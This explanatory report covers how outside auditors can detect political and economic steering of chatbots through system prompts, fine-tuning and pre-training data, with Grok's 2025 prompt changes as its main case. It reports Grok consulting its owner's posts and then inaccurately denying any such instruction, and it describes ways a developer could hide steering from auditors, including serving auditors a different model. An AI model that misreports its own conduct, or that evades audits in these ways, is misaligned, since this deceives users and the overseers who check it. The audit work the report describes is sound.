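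Published prompts can be wrong too. That same month, xAI blamed a burst of antisemitic answers on instructions that included the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI was updating the history by hand, so the omission may have been an oversight, but anyone who relied on the history would have missed a line that xAI itself considered harmful. In 2025 Willison reported that Anthropic's published prompts also left out the descriptions of various tools, where a developer could, for example, tell the model which sources to prefer.

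An auditor can run the model through the API with the published prompt and use the permutation test to compare its answers with the app's. However, a difference could also come from other parts of the app.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is the best-documented case of a company changing a chatbot's politics through its prompt, because xAI published many of the changes and its owner, Elon Musk, publicly discussed Grok's answers. Most of the dates below come from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025).

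| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | An employee adds a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt without permission. Grok repeats the idea in public. xAI removes the text and starts publishing Grok's prompts. |
| Mid-May | A new prompt warns Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media. |
| June | Musk accuses Grok of "parroting legacy media" on political violence and promises a fix. |
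| July 6 | xAI tells Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well supported. |
| Before July 11 | Grok praises Adolf Hitler. xAI apologises and withdraws the "politically incorrect" instruction. |
| July 9 | xAI launches Grok 4. |
| July 11 | xAI tells Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly. |
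| July 15 | xAI brings back an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers. It also tells Grok 4 not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. |

The Decoder dates the first July change to July 6, but Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that xAI made it on Monday, which was July 7. When a company copies its prompts to a website by hand, the publication date may also differ from the date users began to get different answers.

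Some changes in the answers followed Musk's complaints closely. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning, and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his (WUSF, 2025). Outsiders seldom get such direct evidence of what an owner intends.

The instruction to disregard Musk's beliefs has a different history. Soon after Grok 4's launch, users noticed that it often searched X for Musk's posts before answering contested questions. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it looked up Musk's posts and then wrote that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision", according to AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025).

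Grok 4's prompt contained no instruction to search for Musk's views. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it contained an instruction to find sources representing all parties. Willison's explanation was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and inferred that it should consult him. xAI later gave much the same account. Changing the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

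On July 13 xAI said in a comment in the prompt that a fix to the underlying model was coming. On July 15 it announced the new instruction, which required answers to come from the model's "independent analysis". An outsider reading the original prompt would have found nothing about Musk, even though his opinions were affecting the answers. Asking the model wouldn't have helped much either. When AFP asked Grok whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk, it denied this. The denial was consistent with the published prompt but didn't show how often the model consulted him anyway.

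### The New York Times analysis

The New York Times measured how the successive prompts affected Grok's answers. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times, which recreated earlier versions of the chatbot.

One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose, citing a lack of neutral statistics. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

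By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved right, particularly those on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData. But an update just after the Hitler episode shifted the answers markedly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

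The overall count is weaker evidence of a general rightward shift than it sounds. Suppose 23 answers moved right, 14 moved left and 4 stayed the same, which fits the proportions the Times reported. If each of the 37 that moved were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 19% of the time. But the reporters examined thousands of answers in all, which gave them a better basis for judging whether an individual answer had changed. The breakdown by subject is more informative than the total, in which opposite movements on economic and social questions partly cancel out.

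The most useful finding for economic policy is that the answers on the economy moved even though the known instructions concerned the media and political correctness. Searching the prompts for words like "tax" or "wages" would have given no reason to expect this. The model may have treated distrust of the media as a sign of a broader conservative outlook, or it may have stopped relying on some of the sources behind its earlier economic answers, but the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, an auditor has to run a prompt to learn how it affects economic answers, because its wording may not indicate the effect.

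The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. The Decoder calls it "Unprompted Grok" and reports that its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public version was a deliberate editorial choice. The comparison supports the claim that the prompts caused much of the slant, because the slant shrinks without them.

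However, "unprompted" may be too strong a word. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's GitHub collection included text that the company added to API requests. *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, found about 1,240 extra tokens on every request it sent to Grok 4.7 through the API. The team could neither read nor change this text. Parikh thinks it may contain hidden instructions, but its source and effect are unknown.

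### Why re-running old prompts works

In a re-run, the auditor puts the same questions to the same model on the same day and changes only the prompt. If the answers differ by more than they do between repeated runs of one prompt, the prompt caused the difference. Comparing saved answers from May and July can't separate the prompt's effect from that of everything else that changed. A re-run works even if the auditor suspected nothing in May, as long as somebody kept the old prompt.

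A careful researcher re-running the prompts would use a fixed snapshot of the model and ask the questions in random order, switching between prompts throughout. Any unannounced change to the service would then affect the answers under every prompt about equally. The researcher would also include a neutral prompt of similar length, in case the prompt's length, rather than its content, changes the answers.

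The auditor can also remove one sentence at a time. If removing the sentence about small employers returns the hypothetical model's answers to what they were, and removing other sentences doesn't, that sentence is responsible. This is harder when two sentences have the same effect, because either may be enough alone, so the auditor has to remove both.

A re-run can't recover the effect of a change to the model itself. The total change in a service's answers has two parts:

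total change = (new model, new prompt − new model, old prompt) + (new model, old prompt − old model, old prompt)

When a service changes both its system prompt and its model, an auditor can split the shift in its answers into the effect of the prompt change on the new model and the effect of replacing the model. Suppose a service's answers on the minimum wage averaged −0.20 in May and +0.10 in July, on a scale from −1 (left-wing) to +1 (right-wing). The auditor runs the May prompt on the July model and gets −0.05. The prompt change then accounts for 0.10 − (−0.05) = 0.15 of the shift, and the model change for −0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.15. With only the July model, the auditor could measure the prompt's effect but not the model's. Measuring the model's effect also requires the May model or answers saved from it, collected in the same way.

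This matters for Grok because xAI launched Grok 4 midway through the period the Times studied. Running every prompt on one model would show how the prompts changed that model's answers, but not what users experienced when Grok 4 arrived. The record of prompts was also incomplete. A re-run using the July prompts from GitHub would have left out the unpublished lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic answers, and could have understated the effect of the instructions in use.

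The API also leaves out the posts that the chatbot on X is replying to. A re-run is therefore better evidence of which direction a prompt can move answers than of how far it moved the answers the public saw.

### How far a prompt can move economic answers

Prompts can change answers a lot when their writers don't try to be subtle. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote 12 system prompts of 70 to 250 words, each giving the model a political persona in one of four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian) and at one of three strengths. The most extreme economic-left persona, for example, treated all wealth as theft.

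Each model answered 70 statements from a political quiz under each persona and under an ordinary prompt, choosing from five options between "Strongly Disagree" and "Strongly Agree". The researchers repeated everything ten times, for 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores each factor explained:

share explained = variation due to the factor / total variation

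| Source of variation | Economic scores | Social scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Different responses of models to the same prompt | 8.4% | 5.1% |

On economic questions, the choice of prompt explained about 35 times as much variation as the choice of model. This doesn't show that prompts cause 88% of the political slant in ordinary use, because Bućan and colleagues chose personas from opposite ends of the spectrum, which they acknowledge partly guarantees a large share for the prompt. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, so the model explained over 90% of the variation instead. The more informative result is that none of the seven models kept its usual position when the persona changed.

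The strongest economic-right persona moved the models by an average of 52 points on the researchers' two-dimensional map, which measures economic and social views from 0 to 100. The strongest economic-left persona moved them by 38. Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had more room to move right, and the larger shift doesn't show that they were easier to push that way. A model that starts at 70, where 100 is the far left, can move only 30 points to the left but 70 to the right. On the economic scale, the models ended up closer to the left-wing target (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.5). Starting on the left may also explain part of the larger rightward shift that Törnberg and Schimmel found when askers revealed their politics.

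Stronger wording did not always have a stronger effect. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most extreme left-wing persona than under the middle one. An auditor who deliberately steers a model to check a test should therefore measure the effect of each wording.

Prompts also affected answers on subjects they did not mention. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues used four personas that stated views only on economics and the power of government. Each model's scores on social questions still varied by 32 to 62 points across the four. This fits the Grok case, where instructions about the media affected economic answers. It also makes control questions harder to choose, because an economic instruction may also change answers to social questions.

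Length alone had little effect. A neutral persona about as long as the strongest political ones moved DeepSeek's model by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the political personas.

Independently trained models also responded alike. Under the strongest economic-right persona, the models' answers tended to shift most on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. An auditor who suspects that a secret prompt is steering a model might write a likely instruction, run it on several open models and check whether it shifts the same answers that changed in the suspect service. The correlations were only 0.34 to 0.46 for the mildest personas, so this method would probably work less well for subtle steering. A match also would not prove that the developer used that instruction.

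These results all come from forced choices. Models picked the neutral option 38% of the time at baseline but only 2% of the time under the most extreme left-wing persona. In a free answer, a model might have kept more of its caveats. The personas also replaced the usual prompt and specified the model's beliefs, so the study doesn't estimate the effect of a single sentence about small employers in a long, otherwise ordinary prompt.

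### Steering that leaves no trace in the prompt

A clean prompt is good evidence only that nobody steered the answers through the prompt. Someone could still steer them through search, and a test by the studio Convovo shows how much search may matter. On October 21, 2026, Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each. The models could search the web and had to name one candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that, among answers naming a candidate from one of the two main parties, Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 and GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111.

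Antipov reports that Grok cited X in 41% of its answers and a conservative voter guide in 39%, while GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok also looked more often for information on taxes, immigration and crime, while GPT looked more often for information on healthcare and abortion.

When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Refusals thus mostly replaced Grok's strong preference for Republicans. Search may have produced that preference, but Convovo also changed the question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. Even if it did, it wouldn't show why Grok's searches favoured those sources. xAI could have trained the model to prefer them, ranked them higher in its search tool or mentioned them in the hidden 1,240 tokens, or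 the model could have learned to favour them without anyone intending it.

The consumer apps refused to recommend a candidate at all. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, OpenAI replied to the study that the API does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to applying the study's percentages to ChatGPT users. Filters may explain the apps' refusals. They work outside the model, so reading the prompt or re-running it through the API might not reveal them.

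Outsiders have even less to read when a developer steers a model through training. The hypothetical developer could train scepticism of minimum wages into the model's weights and still publish a neutral prompt. Re-running its old prompts would show no difference, because they would all run on the same altered model. To detect the change, an outsider would need a copy of the model from before the training, or saved answers from that earlier version.

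## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Some developers publish a model both before and after they train it to act as an assistant. Meta released Llama 3.1 in both forms, for example, so anyone with suitable hardware can put the same questions to the base model and the tuned model. Suppose the hypothetical developer had also released both. If the base model's answers about minimum-wage increases are balanced and the tuned model's are sceptical, then post-training introduced the scepticism, because both versions learned from the same web text.

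post-training shift = tuned model's lean − base model's lean

Subtracting the base model's lean from the fine-tuned model's gives the combined effect of everything the developer did after pre-training, most of which has nothing to do with economic policy. The method also needs a reliable measurement of the base model's lean. Researchers disagree about which way base models lean, and much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how they questioned the models.

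### Tuned models to the left of their base models

Aldahoul and colleagues compared three families of open models before and after fine-tuning, using the voter surveys from 2022 and 2024. Each model answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most common answer. They then placed the models and voters on the original scale of their analysis, which is wider than the 0-to-1 version they used for single issues. On the 2022 survey, the average strong Democrat scored −3.06 and the average strong Republican about +4.2.

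| Family | Shift to the left, 2022 survey | Shift to the left, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

All but one of the base models scored within about a point of voters who identify with neither party. The tuned models clustered near strong Democrats, at around −2.75 on the 2022 survey. Qwen shifted 3.4 points, nearly half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

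The exception was Llama, whose base model already scored −1.73 on the 2022 survey, well over half as far from zero as the tuned model. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or substantially amplifies the partisan pattern, and amplification better describes the 2022 result for Llama.

Post-training also made the answers more consistent. The researchers scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, then calculated the variance of each model's answers:

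variance = 1 − (average answer)²

Variance ranges from 0, for a model that always takes the same side, to 1, for a model that splits its answers evenly between the two sides. The median voter had a variance of about 0.79, which corresponds to taking the same side on roughly 73% of questions. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, which corresponds to roughly 81% of questions. The base models were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while the tuned models were about as consistent as strong partisans.

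An even mix of liberal and conservative answers can come from a moderate model or from one whose answers have nothing to do with the proposals. The researchers dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base model picked whichever option came first on every question. The other three base models gave the same answer under both orders of the options more than 85% of the time, so they weren't choosing by position. However, a model that supported every proposal would also pass this check, and it could still score near the centre if the survey mixed liberal and conservative proposals.

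Faulborn and colleagues found a shift in the same direction, using a formula that cancels out a model's tendency to agree. They tested older versions of Falcon, Llama and Mistral. The base models all had overall scores near zero, while the tuned versions scored to the left on both economic and cultural questions. The separate economic result is especially useful here because Aldahoul and colleagues' scores combine all the subjects in the surveys.

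### A lean that was already in the base model

Ceron and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes its training data and intermediate versions. They could therefore compare the model after each stage of training with the text used in that stage.

To measure the model's stances, the researchers used 239 policy statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They phrased each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each phrasing, or 2,160 per statement. They averaged the answers into a score from −1 (always against) to +1 (always for) on each of eight policy issues.

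Every version of OLMo 3, including the base model, leaned towards a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and against "liberal economic policy", which in the European sense means policy that favours free markets. The base model's stances were weaker than those of the tuned versions, and two of its eight were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

For the training data, the researchers calculated a similar score on each issue:

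stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

Political documents were rarer in the post-training data than in the pre-training data, but more one-sided. The example answers contained 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.77 in the main pre-training collection. On most issues, the stance expressed in the post-training data was also stronger.

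Liberal economic policy was the only issue on which the stance was stronger in the pre-training data. If OLMo 3 is typical, an auditor has less reason to assume that post-training caused a lean on economics than on any other subject. But only OLMo 3 had data available for every stage, so nobody knows whether other model families follow the same pattern. The correlation between data and answers was about as high for the base model (0.91 to 0.92) as for the later versions (0.93 to 0.96). This is consistent with the lean originating early, but a correlation can't establish that it did.

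### Post-training that narrows the range of answers

Post-training can also make a model's text less partisan. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the Llama model that Aldahoul and colleagues tested. Tam had both versions continue 84 unfinished sentences.

The base model's text was often partisan, though not always for the same side. It completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster, and it described access to abortion as a right. The tuned model produced balanced text for every political prompt. It described Medicare for All neutrally and listed arguments on both sides about abortion.

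Tam also compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. A prompt's partisan score is its position along that direction, with Republican text on the positive side. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25. The tuned model's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, which is less than a quarter as wide. But because Tam derived the direction from the tuned model, the base model's scores aren't a reliable measure of its partisanship.

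Nearly all of the tuned model's internal scores were on the Republican side, although its text was neutral. Tam attributes most of this to the set of tweets used in the analysis, and part of the rest to a formal style with numbered points, which was more common in Republicans' tweets. An auditor who relied only on these scores would have called a balanced model right-leaning.

Tam then broke the internal activity down into thousands of separate patterns and identified five with recognisable political content, including one about crime and inflation. Some of the 84 prompts activated these patterns in the base model, but none did in the tuned model. Tam also added two of the patterns to the models' internal activity while they were writing. When Tam added the pattern for anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model kept describing what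 the programmes were designed to do.

However, the political structure remained. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction had made it reverse its stances. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the structure from the text without removing it. The evidence comes from one small model, and Tam identified the political patterns by reading the tweets that activated them most.

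For an auditor, the main lesson is to measure the spread of a model's answers as well as their average. Suppose an outsider asks three versions of a model to continue the words "Raising the minimum wage would", many times each:

| Version | For an increase | Against | Balanced | Against minus for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 points |
| Tuned model, no steering | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 points |
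| Tuned model, steered | 5% | 25% | 70% | 20 points |

The first two versions have the same average lean, but a user would experience them very differently. The steered version gives balanced answers far more often than the base model, so it is less partisan by that measure, but it is the only one of the three that leans on average.

### Why the results differ

A base model only continues documents, so it may not answer a question. After "Should the state raise its minimum wage?" it might write four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Researchers add a cue to get an answer, and the choice of cue can determine the result.

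When Faulborn and colleagues asked the base version of Llama 2 7B to "give your opinion on the provided statement", it leaned moderately to the left. When they wrote "Please respond to the provided statement", it leaned strongly to the right, while the tuned version leaned left. A base model's average can therefore be close to zero even when different prompts produce opposite leanings. Faulborn and colleagues kept relatively few of the base models' answers because many were poor, and they acknowledge that prompting may not be the best way to measure bias in these models.

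The number of answers matters too, because a base model's lean may be too weak to show in a small sample. Suppose a base model takes the left-wing side of a question 55% of the time. In 2,160 answers, as in Ceron and colleagues' study, the expected split is 1,188 to 972. If the answers are independent, a model with no lean would almost never produce a split that uneven. In ten answers, as in Aldahoul and colleagues' study, the left-wing side would win a majority only about half the time. A model that leaned left in the first study could therefore easily be placed near the centre in the second.

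All three studies included a base model from the Falcon family. Aldahoul and colleagues and Faulborn and colleagues found theirs close to the centre, while Ceron and colleagues found that theirs mostly leaned the same way as OLMo 3. The studies tested different versions of Falcon, so the models may really differ. But the results are also consistent with a slight left lean across the Falcon base models that only the study with the most answers could detect.

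The format explains some of the conflict over tuned models, since a survey that allows only "Support" or "Oppose" rules out the balanced answers that Tam observed. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, did allow neutral answers. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models whether they supported or opposed the position in each post, were neutral or were not sure. They also had the models write replies. Neutral answers became more common after post-training in all three families they compared:

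| Family | Neutral answers, base model | Neutral answers, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |

The increase supports Tam's finding that post-training teaches neutrality. But Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam tested, was neutral only 11.4% of the time here. Asking a model for its stance seems to produce far more one-sided answers than asking it to finish a sentence, even when neutrality is an option.

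Results also depend on the method in studies outside politics. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that tuned models often show less bias than base models when a question mentions race or gender openly, but that bias can persist when the cue is indirect. For example, models showed little prejudice when a prompt named a person's race but a good deal when dialect hinted at it. An economic audit could include a similar indirect test. As well as asking both versions of a model for views on the minimum wage, the auditor could have them grade two equally good student essays, one for an increase and one against.

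### Models steered through fine-tuning on purpose

Researchers have deliberately trained models to lean left or right, which provides a positive control for this method. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, began with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a largely conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. They turned the posts into training data in three steps:

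1. A large open model, Llama 3 70B, selected posts that clearly expressed the intended ideology.
2. For each post, the same model wrote an instruction that the post could answer.
3. It then wrote one answer that fitted the ideology and another that opposed it, so that training could reward the first over the second.

The resulting sets were small, with 2,800 right-leaning examples and 2,300 left-leaning ones. Agiza and colleagues used them to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single graphics processor, adjusting only a small fraction of each model's weights. They gave the models the Political Compass Test at intervals during training and plotted their positions on its economic and social axes. The models moved in the intended direction, but they moved much less when the researchers trained them on posts without instructions.

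One right-leaning example mentions no policy, but training on examples like it could still affect economic answers. The instruction is a question about how the model checks the credibility of its sources. In the rewarded answer, the model relies on the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart, while in the rejected one it favors the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC. A model that learned this preference might cite different research on the minimum wage, even if wages never came up in training.

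The sample answers also show how a quiz can miss steering. A tuned Llama model, apparently one of the left-leaning versions, strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment. The Political Compass Test would normally count that as a right-wing answer, but the model's reasons were that low inflation helps people left behind by "decades of stagnant wages" and makes the economy more equitable. An auditor who recorded only the agreement would have misclassified the answer as right-wing.

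Wachter and colleagues made similar controls from models that companies had already tuned. They trained GPT-3.5 on liberal and conservative material to create Left-GPT and Right-GPT, and did the same with Llama 3.2 1B. Each version gave 105 free-text responses to each of 105 statements on economic and social policy. A judge model classified each response as agreeing, disagreeing or avoiding a position.

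| Model | Responses that avoided a position |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, as released | 92.55% |
| Left-GPT | 0.42% |
| Right-GPT | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, as released | 55.02% |
| Left-Llama | 3.54% |
| Right-Llama | 12.56% |

When the models took a position, Wachter and colleagues' measure separated the left-leaning versions from the right-leaning ones. The comparison is a little circular because the researchers calibrated the measure on the same models. It also rests on unequal amounts of evidence, since GPT-3.5 took a position in only about 820 of its 11,025 responses, while Left-GPT did so in nearly all of them.

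The fall in refusals was much more obvious than the shift in lean, so the changes to these models are easy to detect, like those in the models trained on DeepSeek's answers about China. Neither study tested a mild change of emphasis or steered a model on a single policy such as the minimum wage. The studies show that a few thousand examples can shift a model's economic answers, but not that a before-and-after comparison would detect subtle steering.

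### Separating steering from ordinary post-training

Left-GPT and GPT-3.5 differ by one intervention, which researchers carried out for a known purpose. A base model and its tuned version differ by the whole of post-training. Even if a developer has steered the model, the shift combines two effects:

post-training shift = effect of ordinary training + effect of steering

Ordinary training can have a large effect by itself. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular collections of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks that teach a model to follow instructions. Neither collection has a political purpose. The researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

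On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the WildChat model learned its neutrality from GPT-3.5's cautious answers. A developer could therefore change its model's politics by choosing one general-purpose dataset over another, even if it made the choice for another reason, such as price.

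The next stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the model's stances less. Both answers in a standard pair tend to take the same political position, so the model learns little about politics from the comparison. In one exception, a training method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. This stage could also reshape the model's stances when the researchers deliberately built pairs whose answers differed in values. People who compare answers may also introduce a political lean unintentionally.

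An auditor can estimate the effect of ordinary training with control questions, as in comparisons over time. Suppose positive scores mean right-wing answers, on a scale from −1 to +1:

| | Base model | Tuned model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-wage questions | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Other economic questions | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

excess shift = 0.20 − (−0.15) = 0.35

In this example, ordinary training moved the model's answers to the left, while steering moved its minimum-wage answers to the right. The raw shift of 0.20 is smaller than the effect of the steering because the two effects partly cancel out. If they had cancelled out completely, the minimum-wage answers would not have moved, and the auditor would have found the steering only by noticing that all the other answers had shifted.

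Other companies' models provide a second, rough comparison. On the 2022 survey, the three families that Aldahoul and colleagues tested moved left by 1.0 to 3.4 points. A fourth family that moved right would stand out, but if steering reduced its leftward shift from 3 points to 1.5, it would still fall within that range.

The cleanest test would be to repeat the post-training without the suspicious examples and compare the two tuned models. An outsider can do this only if the developer publishes its post-training data as well as its base model, as the Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo 3.

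### Leading closed models have no public base model

Outsiders cannot make this comparison directly on the assistants that most people use, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give them access only to tuned versions of their leading models. Tam points out that nobody outside these companies can repeat the analysis on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The obvious substitutes for the developer's own base model are weak. An outsider could use another company's open base model, but the two models would also differ in training text and design. An earlier snapshot of the same product is a better comparison, but it has already been through post-training, so comparing it with the current version reveals only what changed between them. If the hypothetical developer had trained its scepticism of minimum wages into its first release, the comparison could miss it because every later version might have it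 too.

Results from open models suggest that ordinary post-training often moves models to the left, so closed models plausibly moved left too. But these results can't show how far a particular closed model moved or whether its developer wanted it to, because companies differ in the people they hire, the answers they reward and the editorial voice they want. Tam also expects that a model such as Grok would have a different internal structure from Llama's.

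Even when a company publishes a base model, outsiders depend on the company's description of the training data. Developers often finish pre-training with a smaller, more carefully selected set of text. For OLMo 3, this last stage used about 10% of the computing power spent on pre-training. Ceron and colleagues found that the text in this stage was no more left-leaning than the rest, with 1.66 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. But a developer could add a few thousand articles on the costs of minimum wages at this stage and still truthfully call the result a base model.

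### Steering through the pre-training data

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version will miss any steering already in the base model, because both models will lean. The best test of whether a slant can survive fine-tuning concerns governments rather than developers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of news that the Chinese state had written or selected.

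They first looked for such news in CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, shared long passages with it. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the proportion ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer couldn't remove the material just by blocking official sources.

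Waight and colleagues then tested the effect on a model. They continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B with one of three sets of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date
- a random sample of Chinese web text without either kind of article

They gave each resulting model the same standard post-training in English. They then asked about China's leaders, institutions and political system and compared the answers with those of the model without the extra text. If the extra text had no effect, each model should have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

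After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy, not an autocracy, while the model trained on general web text answered that it was an autocracy. The comparison with the matched articles shows that the effect did not come only from training on more Chinese news about the same events.

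The slant also survived ordinary post-training, so an outsider who tested only what that post-training changed would have missed the cause. This suggests that the hypothetical developer could steer a model without leaving a trace in the post-training data, for example by training it earlier on many copies of reports by groups that oppose minimum wages. But Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles were a large addition. English text about minimum wages is plentiful, so the developer would probably need much more material to have the same effect.

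Waight and colleagues had no access to the base versions of commercial models, so they compared each model's answers in Chinese and English. If Chinese state media had influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Human raters compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, both translated into the same language, and judged the one originally in Chinese more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed the same pattern on real users' questions, and the researchers have since replicated the language difference on newer models.

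The researchers also tested 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. When asked in the local language, models tended to be more favourable towards governments with tighter media control. This is a correlation, and other differences between countries could contribute to it. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, said the findings are not evidence that AI companies set out to please these governments, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. The companies collected text from a web that governments had already shaped.

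The language comparison would be less useful for detecting slanted material on the minimum wage. It works for China because the state's articles are mostly in one language, but a developer could add reports on wages in English or translate them into every language its model uses.

An outsider could instead compare the base models of several companies and look for one whose answers are unusually sceptical of minimum wages. Ceron and colleagues found that the stances in four collections of pre-training text were very similar overall, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight issues, so an outlier would deserve attention. But liberal economic policy was one of only two issues on which both of the less curated collections differed significantly from the more curated ones in strength of stance. A base model could therefore give unusual answers on economics because of how its developer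 filtered web pages for quality.

Another of Waight and colleagues' tests could help show what text a closed model was trained on. They took 20-word phrases distinctive of state media, gave commercial models the first ten words and checked whether the models produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. An auditor could do the same with distinctive sentences from reports opposing a minimum wage increase and from equally well-known reports supporting one. If the model could complete far more sentences from one side, that side's reports probably appeared more often in its training data. The developer might have added them deliberately, or other websites might have copied them more often.

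## What questioning a model from outside cannot reveal

Outsiders have to judge closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly by questioning them and reading their answers. If a developer steered a model's answers on the minimum wage, it could hide this by making the steering slight, rare or hard to score, or by serving a different version of the model to people who look like auditors.

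### Small shifts need large samples

Suppose an auditor scores answers about the minimum wage before and after a suspected change. If each group has n independent scores with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has this standard error:

standard error = σ × √(2 / n)

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly that large, chance would push the measured difference below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting the shift δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

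n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ / δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 63 scores per group. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the memory effect in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, takes about 1,570, and a twentieth takes about 6,280. If the auditor also subtracts the change in control questions, the calculation involves four averages instead of two, so detecting a shift of a tenth takes about 3,140 scores in each of four groups. These figures assume a single test. An auditor who runs many tests needs a stricter threshold and larger samples.

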